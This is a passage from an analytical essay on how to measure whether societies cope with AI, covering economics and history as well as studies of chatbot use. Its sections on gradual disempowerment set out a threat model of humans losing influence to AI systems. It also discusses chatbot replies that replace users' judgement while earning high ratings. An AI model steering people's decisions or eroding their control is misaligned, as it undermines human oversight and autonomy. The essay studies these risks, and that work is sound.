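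This finding is strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure control. Someone whose judgement is being replaced may find the experience pleasant, and their ratings drop only if they notice and mind. A survey asking citizens whether they are happy with decisions made by AI would have the same weakness. The finding is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Many people may also want someone else to decide. They could still have control if they were able to take the decisions back later, but a thumbs up doesn't show whether they are.

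Companies use human preferences to train AI, so high ratings for disempowering answers could encourage more of them. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts written to invite such answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but it also means the preference model did little to prevent these answers.

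### What daily users say about themselves

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all daily chatbot users. Researchers visited them at home or at work, interviewed them for about two hours, and in some cases went through their recent chats with them. Most felt AI had made them more capable. One woman kept using her chatbot even after it failed to produce a promised presentation hours before she met investors, because it had also helped her leave a religious cult.

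Participants were much less likely to feel that they had gained influence over institutions. Some said AI helped them deal with complex systems. One father, for example, learned enough about autism to judge his son's clinicians. But participants generally did not feel more able to shape the job market, government or AI itself. A German actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." This pattern makes gradual disempowerment hard to detect, because each person can feel more powerful while doubting that people can change course together.

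The two studies could lead to different conclusions about the same event. One participant credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She saw these as gains, but a classifier reading the chats might have flagged the AI for judging other people and telling her what to do about them. Participants with the least stable lives tended to report the largest gains, while in the Claude study, signs of vulnerability were associated with more potential for disempowerment. So some of the people AI helps most may also be the most at risk, and neither study followed people long enough to find out which effect is larger.

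Beacock and colleagues interviewed a small sample of enthusiastic users between April and July 2025, before AI agents that carry out tasks on their own were widespread. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the work. The study is good evidence that people can feel empowered by AI, but it can't establish how often that feeling is accurate.

### Where people are still steering

Actions are often better evidence of control than feelings. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have favoured or supported them. The only result that went the other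 way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review such projects. CNBC's description of all 41 measures as restrictions therefore isn't quite right.

The successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports that by mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 results had favoured limits.

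These votes show that people in some places can refuse part of the AI industry and are willing to do so. They also show that AI depends on land and electricity, which communities can withhold even if employers no longer need residents' work. It is less clear how much effect the votes will have, since a developer turned away by one town can try another. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expected construction to slow, but they attributed this to Democrats winning several governorships. It would be useful to count how many of the affected projects are cancelled, move, or go ahead anyway.

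The votes were also mainly about the data centres themselves. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns including energy bills, land use and local control. A town can ban data centres while its employers, banks and schools hand their decisions to AI that runs in another state, and the ballot results would not show this.

Ballot results also can't show whether people understand the work that AI does for them. One way to test this would be to ask them to explain it. A scientific conference, for instance, could let authors use AI as much as they liked but require them to explain their papers on video. This would check whether a person still understands the result, which none of the adoption statistics can show. The test would be easy to weaken, though, because authors could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and viewers couldn't ask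 them questions.

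## How the choice of measure changes the historical record

People who say that societies coped with earlier technologies rarely name a measure, and the answer depends heavily on which one they use. The table applies all five measures to seven transitions, each in one country or region. A transition passes on output if output per head was no lower than before it began, and on health if people lived as long or grew as tall as before. It passes on political inclusion if most adults had an effective say in government, and on institutions if the main governing bodies survived or changed under the rules already in force. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts. "Not tested" means there is no usable evidence or the technology did not threaten what the measure tracks, as with human control, which no earlier machine could have taken over.

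| Transition | Output | Health | Political inclusion | Institutions | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming, Europe | Not tested | Fail, then pass by the Iron Age | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Printing, German lands to 1650 | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Pass in 1500, mixed by 1650 | Not tested |
| Industry, Britain | Pass | Mixed in 1840, pass by 1914 | Fail in 1840, pass by 1928 | Pass | Not tested |
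| Cotton, United States to 1860 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Not tested |
| Industry, Japan to 1912 | Pass | Mixed | Fail | Mixed | Not tested |
| Industry, Soviet Union | Pass | Fail in 1933, pass by 1970 | Fail in 1940, mixed by 1991 | Pass in 1940, fail in 1991 | Not tested |
| Oil, Kuwait | Pass | Pass | Fail | Mixed | Not tested |
| Number that pass, earlier reading | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Number that pass, later reading | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

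Some of these marks are debatable. The German lands fail on health because of the Thirty Years' War, of which printing was at most one cause. The United States fails on health mainly because of data on the heights of white soldiers. Japan gets a mixed mark because its life tables show hardly any gain in life expectancy between the 1890s and about 1910. The marks also depend on the date chosen. The United States passes on institutions in 1860, but eleven states had seceded by the summer of 1861.

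Five of the seven transitions pass on output whether measured at the earlier or the later date, but none passes on political inclusion at the earlier date. Measuring later improves the results on health but worsens those on institutions, which have had more time to fall. Only Britain eventually passes on all four measures that can be applied, and it didn't do so until 1928. Britain is also probably the example people cite most when arguing that societies adapt.

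These counts illustrate the effect of the choice of measure. They are not estimates of a success rate, because the seven cases are not a random sample and are not independent, since British mills ran largely on American cotton. The counts also depend on the thresholds. If the test of political inclusion were only that more people had a say than before, Britain in 1840, Japan after 1890 and Kuwait after 1963 would all pass, and the count at the earlier reading would rise from none to three.

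### The Soviet Union

The Soviet case divides the measures most sharply. In 1928 Stalin launched the first of a series of five-year plans to turn a farming country into an industrial one. Farming then employed 87 per cent of workers but produced only 48 per cent of output, according to a survey of recent research by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), *New Russian Economic History*. The average worker outside farming therefore produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. If productivity in each sector stayed the same, moving 10 per cent of the workforce out of farming would raise output by

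10 × (0.52 / 0.13) − 10 × (0.48 / 0.87) ≈ 34 per cent.

About 30 per cent of the workforce made this move in twelve years.

Robert Allen, whose work on British wages introduced the idea of Engels' pause, thinks the Soviet economy performed well. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his book *Farm to Factory* (2003), he ranks it just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century. He gives most of the credit to two policies. The state put much more of its investment into heavy industry, which made the machines for further growth. It also gave factories output targets and covered their losses, so they hired people a profit-seeking firm would not have hired.

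Allen simulated the economy with and without each policy. Investment in heavy industry raised output in 1939 by 21 per cent, and covering the factories' losses raised it by another 20. Collectivisation, in which the state forced peasants to give up their own farms and join collective ones, added only 5 per cent. Even that is doubtful, because the full simulation overshoots actual output by nearly 6 per cent, which is more than the estimated effect of collectivisation.

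Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014) take a less favorable view of Soviet industrialization in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*. They find that monopolies under the tsars had held industry back by restricting output to keep profits high, and that Soviet production targets removed much of this restriction. But Soviet productivity in both farming and industry was well below its pre-war trend in almost every year. In their model, removing the monopolies while leaving all the other tsarist obstacles in place would have produced at least a third more manufactured goods than the Soviet Union did. Allen doubts that the tsars would have reformed on anything like Japan's scale.

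The disagreement is largely about the baseline. The next table takes Allen's simulation and several other comparisons that Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe.

| Baseline for Soviet output in the late 1930s | Soviet output by comparison |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union in 1928 | Much higher |
| Tsarist growth continued | About the same |
| Private farming kept, industry planned (Allen) | About 5 per cent higher |
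| Japan's policies and productivity | Much lower |
| No revolution in 1917 | Higher, but the estimate is fragile |

The 1928 level is the easiest baseline to beat and the most misleading, because part of the later growth was recovery. Revolution and civil war had cut output per head to 63 per cent below its 1913 level by 1921, and it had not fully recovered when the plans began. The growth after 1928 was real, but the case that it required Stalin's methods is weak. Allen himself thinks industry would have grown almost as fast without collectivisation.

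Historians also disagree about whether ordinary people gained before the war. In *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, Allen estimates that consumption per head rose 27 per cent between 1928 and 1937, with all the gains going to city dwellers and people who moved to cities. Real wages fell in most urban jobs over the same years, but someone who left a village for a factory could consume more than before even at the lower wage. However, Zhuravskaya and colleagues also cite work using Soviet household surveys that found people ate somewhat fewer calories.

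Collectivisation led to the famine of 1932–33. Estimates of the deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Allen calculates that the Soviet Union had 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, almost exactly as many as in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of how the state distributed food. National averages don't show this, since a tonne of grain adds the same amount to output whether the farmer eats it or officials take it away. Stalin's government also executed about a million people for political reasons between 1922 and 1952, and more than 1.5 million prisoners died in its labour camps.

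Life expectancy reflects a famine only while the famine lasts. By the estimates Allen uses, it rose by three years for men and five for women over the 1930s. Someone who compared 1928 with 1939 would see an improvement and miss the millions of deaths in between, because people who died in 1933 do not affect the death rates of 1939. Counting those deaths requires adding up the excess deaths over the whole period.

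After Stalin died in 1953, living standards improved substantially for the typical Soviet citizen, and people grew taller. But in the late 1960s, men's life expectancy began to fall, which is rare in peacetime. Heavier drinking was probably part of the cause. One study estimates that Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol saved about 400,000 lives between 1985 and 1988.

Voters had no real choice for nearly all of this time, because the ballot listed a single approved candidate for each seat. The first national election with competing candidates came in 1989, and the state dissolved in 1991. By then, growth in output per head had fallen from 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s to 0.7 per cent in the 1980s. Allen concedes that the Soviet record looks worse if the comparison runs to 1989 instead of 1970, though still much better than that of most countries that were poor in the 1920s.

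Measured by its institutions, the Soviet Union succeeded for more than sixty years and then failed completely. Yet the events that ended it also gave many of its people their first effective vote. Of these judges, Allen is the most favourable on growth, but he calls collectivisation and political repression "human catastrophes" and dictatorship a model to avoid. Even if he is entirely right about the economy, that would not settle whether Soviet society had adapted successfully.

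### Combining the measures into one score

One way to deal with such conflicts is to put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the results. Suppose a country scores 0.9 each on output, health and institutions but 0.1 on political inclusion.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 |
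| Minimum | The lowest of the four | 0.10 |

A country that scored 0.7 on everything would get 0.70 under all three rules. The average therefore cannot distinguish a moderately successful country from a rich, healthy one that excludes most of its people. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and the minimum depends only on the lowest score.

The best-known composite measure is the Human Development Index of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) defines it as the geometric mean of scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. Kuwait scores about 0.93 for life expectancy, 0.70 for schooling and 0.96 for income, which gives 0.85. UNDP ranks it 29 places lower on this index than on income alone, so the index detects a weakness in schooling that income alone does not show. But the index has no political component, so the suspension of Kuwait's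 parliament in 2024 did not affect it. With a hypothetical fourth score of 0.1 for political freedom, Kuwait's result would fall to 0.50.

The economic historians Pamuk and van Zanden calculated the same index for the nineteenth century, and the United Kingdom's score rose from 0.383 in 1820 to 0.489 in 1870. They conclude that human development improved more in other western European countries, but their numbers only partly support this. The British gain of 0.106 was smaller than France's 0.153, about equal to Germany's, and larger than those of the Netherlands and Sweden. Britain gained more than Sweden, despite a much smaller rise in life expectancy, because its income grew faster and the share of people who could sign their names rose from 53 to 76 per cent. The composite index therefore gives an impression of steady improvement over half a century in which British health made almost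 no progress.

In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a less arbitrary way to weigh one benefit against another, by expressing a country's welfare as an amount of consumption. For France, they ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random person's life in the United States as attractive as a random person's life in France, after allowing for differences in life expectancy, leisure and inequality. Welfare measured this way tracks output per head closely across countries, but with many large deviations, and differences in mortality contribute most to them. Western Europe, for example, comes much closer to the United States than its output suggests.

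A simplified version with only consumption and length of life would be

value of a life = years × (b + ln c),

where c is yearly consumption relative to its starting level and b is the value of a year at that level. Suppose consumption doubles during a transition while life expectancy falls from 40 years to 36. With b = 3, the value of a life rises from 120 to about 133. People who still lived 40 years would need only 38 per cent more consumption to reach 133, so the doubling was worth much less than it appeared. With b = 5, the equivalent gain is just 13 per cent.

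The method makes the trade-off explicit, and evidence on how much people pay to avoid risks to their lives can help set b. Adding political inclusion would require a similar estimate of how much consumption people would give up for an effective vote. That estimate would be hard to trust, partly because people who have never had a vote may not know how much they would value it.

Another option is to require a society to pass every test. This fits the view that some losses are too serious for income to make up for, and it avoids choosing weights. But each added test makes success rarer, so someone who wanted to show that societies never adapt could keep adding tests. If a society had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of passing all five.

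### Adding freedom to the long-run record

The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura has built a composite that does include politics. Prados de la Escosura (2021), in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, combines health, education, material living standards and political freedom. Our World in Data's *Augmented Human Development Index* (2023) gives the formula as

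index = (life expectancy × education × liberal democracy × income)^(1/4).

Prados de la Escosura adjusts the scores for life expectancy and education because both have upper limits and because the quality of health and schooling can improve even when years of life or schooling hardly change. In *Human Development and the Path to Freedom*, he argues that the UN's index captures only basic needs because it leaves out freedom.

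On this measure, the world in 2015 stood at more than five times its 1870 level, according to his summary for the Economic History Society, *Augmented Human Development in the Age of Globalisation*. The gains came at different times from those in income. An earlier working paper, *Human Development in the Age of Globalisation*, finds especially large gains between 1913 and 1970, a period that includes two world wars and the Depression, driven mainly by rising life expectancy.

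The historical trend in inequality between countries also depends on whether differences are measured in relative or absolute terms. Prados de la Escosura finds that relative differences in augmented human development stopped growing around 1929, but absolute differences kept growing until 1960. If one country rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.4 to 0.6, the second country's score falls from four times the first's to three times, while the gap between them widens from 0.3 to 0.4. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer can use the relative measure to support a story about convergence or the absolute measure to support one about division.

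The geometric mean also makes small political changes in very repressive countries look like large achievements. If the score for liberal democracy doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the whole index rises by 19 per cent, as it would if the score for life expectancy doubled. A dictatorship that becomes slightly less repressive can therefore appear to progress as much as a country that greatly improves its people's health. Including freedom is better than leaving it out, but the formula largely determines the size of its effect.

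### A dashboard without a total

In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended reporting several indicators side by side, especially when measuring whether present well-being can last. It compared a single total to a car gauge that adds the speed to the remaining fuel, which would be useless to a driver who needs to know both.

The UN is now trying to agree on such a dashboard. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and the wealth of the richest 1 per cent. It points out that global output fell in only two years between 1980 and 2025, so a test of output growth would almost never have detected a problem. It also uses the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI, and calls it myopic to judge AI by its contribution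 to GDP alone.

A dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall, so the group wanted at least one headline number. They could not agree on which to use. One option adjusts household income down where inequality is above a fixed reference level and up where it is below. Another also subtracts for poor health or a polluted environment.

Both require weights, and the group finds problems with every way of setting them. Statistical methods hide the value judgements, equal weights are essentially arbitrary, expert panels' results depend on who is invited, and people's own preferences are hard to measure. These problems are not a good reason to prefer GDP, because it gives zero weight to most of the things being measured.

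The dashboard has a more serious gap for anyone interested in political inclusion. None of its 31 indicators measures whether people can vote or whether their views affect policy. The closest two measure people's satisfaction with their last experience of public services and their confidence in the civil service. An efficient autocracy could score well on both. Participants in the group's consultations had warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may explain the omission.

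Governments have not yet agreed on which measures to use beyond GDP. The United Nations' *Beyond GDP intergovernmental process resumes* (2026) reports that more than 160 submissions informed a paper circulated in September. The paper found opinion divided between using no headline number, a few, and a single composite. In November, Spain and Malaysia, which are leading the talks, set out a plan for negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Meanwhile, Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain already tracks 59 measures of well-being.

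### Choosing the measure before looking at the cases

With so many measures and rules, almost anyone can find support for their view in the historical record. Suppose a transition has an even chance of passing each of five unrelated tests. An optimist who judges it by the best result and a pessimist who judges it by the worst will reach opposite verdicts 94 per cent of the time, even if they agree on every fact.

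Medical researchers face the same problem. When they test a heart drug, they can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else, and one of these may improve by chance. Journals and regulators therefore expect them to name a primary outcome before the trial begins. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when public registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Registration probably explains at least part of the drop, though perhaps not all of it, because other things also changed over those years.

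Someone using history to make a forecast about AI could follow the same practice by choosing the outcome, baseline, horizon and threshold first, applying them to every case, and reporting other measures as secondary results. The forecast should determine the primary outcome. For example, a forecast that people will keep their say in government has to be tested on political inclusion, even where economic growth was strong.

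Settling on one measure does not help if the researcher can still discard awkward cases. *No True Scotland* warns against restricting the historical evidence in ways that make a theory impossible to refute. For example, an optimist could exclude the Soviet Union on the grounds that Stalin, not industry, caused the deaths. That may be a fair point about causes, but the same reasoning would also exclude the British gains that came from vaccines and sewers.

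Historians cannot choose a measure as blindly as medical researchers can, because they already know what happened. This knowledge tempts them to make the mistake Herbert Butterfield criticised in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), where historians studied the past with reference to the present, sorted people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and produced a story that justified their own society. A writer who treats Manchester in 1840 as a stage on the way to a rich and democratic Britain makes this mistake, because nobody living there knew that the later improvements would come.

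Butterfield might also have objected to the table of seven transitions, since it applies a modern standard of political inclusion to seventeenth-century Germany. That standard is a poor guide to what Germans wanted in 1650. It is more defensible for judging whether the past offers what people today want from AI, provided it was not chosen because the present does well on it. Forecasters have an advantage over historians because most of AI's effects have not happened yet, so forecasters can still write down which result, by which date, would show that they were wrong.

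## Which measures detect gradual disempowerment

Anyone choosing a measure before seeing the results needs a clear idea of the failure it has to detect. For AI, one such failure is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues give a six-step argument for expecting it.

1. Markets, governments and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
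2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, the systems need people less, and deliberate steering gets weaker too.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as apps that profit from compulsive use. AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
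5. The damage spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich without human staff can spend its money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps it to grow richer.
6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift in this way, people can end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate steering "explicit alignment" and the effect of needing people "implicit alignment". Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because it has always been present. An employer who pays too little to live on runs out of workers, a general needs soldiers who will obey, and a belief that ruins everyone who holds it dies out.

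Explicit steering depends on implicit steering more than it seems to. Suppose households spend £70 of every £100 in an economy, so a firm that ignores them loses most of its market. AI firms then start supplying mainly each other, total spending grows tenfold and household spending doubles. Households now spend £140 of every £1,000. They can buy twice as much as before, but their choices have a fifth of the influence they had.

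In *Position*, the version of the paper for a 2025 machine learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues add that decision-makers who refuse to replace people will eventually lose their jobs to others who are willing to do it. Leaders' good intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

The argument depends most on the third step, which requires AI to outperform people in nearly every role, including management and government. If AI did 80 per cent of the work but the rest required people, those people would still have a great deal of bargaining power. The fifth step could also run in reverse, since a government that still answers to voters can tax the company or break it up. Much of the outcome depends on whether governments act while they still need their citizens.

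### Losing a say while living well

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people lose influence but still live well, perhaps better than ever. In the absolute case, they also lose the means to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

A country in the relative case could still count as a success when measured by output, life expectancy, suffrage and the survival of parliament. Its output grows by 10 per cent a year, and AI-designed medicines add a decade to people's lives. It holds clean elections on time, with several parties and a free press. But ministers adopt whatever the AI systems recommend because nobody in government can work out an alternative, and every party promises to do the same.

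Under absolute disempowerment, people's health would eventually get worse, but economic output might not fall, because AI firms can keep producing for each other while people go hungry. Relative disempowerment does not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment, but people who have lost their influence have few ways to prevent it.

### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers have a precise account of when an easy measurement can stand in for the one that matters. Waiting for patients to die makes a trial slow and expensive, so researchers would often rather measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for doing so:

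λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S).

Here λ is the rate at which patients die or fall ill at time t, S is the history of the surrogate measure up to time t, and x is the treatment. For example, if blood pressure is the surrogate, a doctor who knows a patient's blood pressure history cannot predict the risk any better by learning which drug the patient took. The surrogate must also help to predict the true outcome, because otherwise a measure unrelated to that outcome would qualify.

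A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome and still not meet the condition, and a surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. In Prentice's example, a measure of blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which protect the heart in a different way. A cancer treatment can likewise shrink tumours and still kill patients through its side effects.

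For a society, the treatment is the technology, the surrogate might be income, and the true outcome is whether people keep their influence. With C for keeping influence and Y for income, the condition becomes

P(C | Y, technology) = P(C | Y).

The next table gives invented chances that a public can get a law that most people want.

| Technology | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Steam or electricity | 40% | 80% |
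| AI that does most of the work | – | 30% |

When a poor country grows rich through AI, the public's chances fall from 40 to 30 per cent. A historian who knows only the first row would predict that they double to 80. Two countries with the same income have different prospects because they got rich in different ways, which Prentice's condition rules out.

Income may have tracked influence in the past because employers and armies needed people, so they paid them more and, often much later, gave them a say. The link was loose even then, since the American South grew rich on the work of people it enslaved. If that need produced both income and influence, a technology that raises income without needing people would not raise their influence too. Life expectancy has the same weakness as a measure, because a medicine works whether or not anyone needs the patient's labour.

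Prentice suggests that researchers can sometimes repair a poor surrogate by adding measurements that capture what it misses. For a society, that would mean recording how much employers, the tax office and the army still need people, alongside income. But researchers can check a repaired surrogate only against cases where someone has observed both the surrogate and the true outcome, and no country has been through this transition yet.

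### Higher wages, smaller share

An economic model by Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, shows how far income and the need for people could diverge. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. Compute is scarce and some jobs need a lot of it, so knowing how to automate a job does not always make it worth automating.

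Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep rising unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes enormously valuable. His possible examples include energy production, science, decision-making and national security. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows.

As compute expands, machines eventually take on every bottleneck task, though people may still do some of the work alongside them. If only people could do one of these tasks, it would limit output as the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. After that, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If an hour of someone's work would take five units of compute, and each unit could earn £4 elsewhere, employers will pay up to £20 for the hour, however much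 the rest of the economy grows.

The labour share therefore has a bound:

labour share ≤ Σ CEU(s) H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s)),

where H(s) is the number of people with skill s, CEU(s) is the compute needed to replace one of them in their most demanding work, and Q is the compute of all the machines. The sum runs over all skills.

Restrepo puts the world's present compute at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains total between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. With today's machines, the upper bound on labour's share is above 99.9 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to half when machines have between 8,000 and 8 million times their present compute, which is 13 to 23 doublings. At 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which Restrepo cites as a possible long-run figure, labour's share could be at most 8 × 10⁻²⁷. That figure for compute is very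 speculative, but the bound is already below 1 per cent at 10³⁰.

Wages can still rise. Restrepo proves that total wages end up no lower than in an economy without AI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that output were worth more than their wages outside the zone, moving them would raise the economy's total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. The proof covers workers as a group, so some can lose while others gain, and it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

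The table uses invented numbers that fit the model. Before AGI, everyone's combined work produces 80. After AGI, that work is worth 100, and machine compute grows.

| | Before AGI | Compute of 100 | Compute of 1,000 | Compute of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 80 | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Total wages | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Output lost if half of all workers stop | 50% | 25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

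Judged by wages against their old level, this society has adapted successfully in every column. But the potential impact of a general strike, shown in the last row, falls sharply. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". His definition of a bottleneck is close to a definition of bargaining power, so machines are certain to take over the work that gave people leverage. Supplementary jobs could be pleasant and decently paid, but people whose work is not essential have little leverage when they strike.

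### A good early reading

In *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose as it moves to full automation. *Discussion* cites evidence that wages fall when machines take over mainly the most expert parts of a job. It also points out that the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed, in which case workers would not necessarily receive what their work is worth.

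Thompson and colleagues also question how quickly the change will happen. Scarce materials could limit growth, and yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–18. One study they cite estimates that people will remain cheaper than automation for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year. They also noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, was 16 per cent, compared with an average of 62 per cent for people, but later models have scored far higher.

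A different model, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), shows how workers could lose during the transition. It ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the simplest first. Automation raises wages at first because it makes the whole economy more productive, and people move to the tasks that machines cannot do yet. But as those tasks run out, people crowd into the ones that remain. Past a certain point workers are no longer scarce, and they earn only what a machine would for the same work.

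In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. The figures below follow from their formulas, with the wage before any automation set to 1.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | 0% | 50% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Wage | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Labour share | 100% | 100% | 91% | 84% | 32% | 9% |

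Wages are a poor early measure of disempowerment. They still look like a great success when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, but by 91 per cent they have fallen 85 per cent from their peak, even though output has kept growing. The labour share gives some warning, because it starts to fall while wages are still rising.

The table also shows how Restrepo and his critics can both be right. Workers end up with the same wage they had before any automation, which is Restrepo's baseline, but they have lost most of what they earned in a partly automated economy like the present one.

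Korinek and Suh's example sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.2, the same figure Allen used to explain the eventual recovery of British wages. Workers in the example still lose, because the tipping point depends on capital per worker and on how many tasks machines can do, not on the elasticity. The British recovery is therefore weak evidence that wages would recover again.

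The timing of wage changes varies a good deal between the simulations. If machines learn to do everything over 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse and then start growing again from around the ninth year, so a measurement in year five would be too gloomy. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, worsens the outcome, and wages peak after about ten years even when automation proceeds at its traditional pace.

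Prentice also covers this problem. Researchers who use deaths in the first two years of a trial as a stand-in for all deaths must assume that the treatment doesn't affect death rates after that. Early wages are a good guide to later wages only under a similar assumption, which is false in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

### Which measures would move first

The five measures differ in when they would react, and some of them react only in certain versions.

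| Measure | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Retained human control | Early | Early |
| Political inclusion | Early if it tracks influence on policy, not at all if it counts voting rights | Legal rights might still not move |
| Survival of institutions | Fairly early if it tracks power, not at all if it tracks names and rules | Late |
| Life expectancy | Not at all, or it rises | Late |
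| Output per head | Not at all, or it rises | Possibly not at all |

Retained human control comes first almost by definition, since it measures what people are losing. Nobody has a national series for it, and the available tests, such as planting errors for human overseers to catch, cover one organisation at a time. Political inclusion comes next because laws would start to diverge from public opinion before anyone went hungry, though a count of surviving parliaments would give no warning of this.

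Life expectancy belongs near the bottom, even though it is the best of the five measures at detecting absolute disempowerment. By the time people are dying younger because they cannot afford food or heating, they may have no means of changing course. Output is the worst measure because the same process that removes people's influence also makes output grow.

Measures of how much a society needs its people should move before any of the five. They include the labour share, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the output that would be lost in a strike. They give false alarms because they measure a cause of people's influence rather than the influence itself. For example, the labour share can fall because prices jump, and Norway's voters have kept control of their state despite its large oil income. If several of these measures fell at once, that would be a good reason to look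 harder at who is making decisions.

### Is control only a means?

Many people would accept less influence in return for a longer and richer life, and that may not be a mistake. People already let doctors and pilots make decisions for them. If all that matters is how well people's lives go, control is valuable only for what it produces, and a society whose people live very well without it has adapted successfully.

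Even on that view, control has value as insurance. Suppose people who run their own affairs have a welfare of 100 a year, while an AI guardian would give them 150. Each year, either arrangement has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly and cutting welfare to 20. People who have kept control repair the damage in five years, but under a guardian it is permanent. Over a century, welfare averages about 93 a year for those in control and about 75 for those with a guardian. If the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, the averages are about 98 and 122, and the guardian is the better choice. The case for giving up control therefore depends on the risk of failure and on whether people could recover. Present welfare doesn't reveal either, so someone who cares only about welfare still has a reason to measure control.

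Control arguably also matters in itself. An adult whose kind and competent parents arrange her career, marriage and home has lost something even if she would have chosen much the same. The comparison is imperfect because few people have ever had that kind of control over a whole society. It is more persuasive when applied to the question of what counts as a good life. If AI systems also shape the culture in which people form their wishes, satisfaction may show only that the systems have taught people to like what they are given. Similarly, Restrepo thinks work gives people a sense that others would miss them, and neither a dividend nor a longer life replaces that.

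I don't expect argument to settle whether control is valuable in itself, but forecasters can avoid the question by reporting welfare and control separately.

### Ownership, redistribution and law

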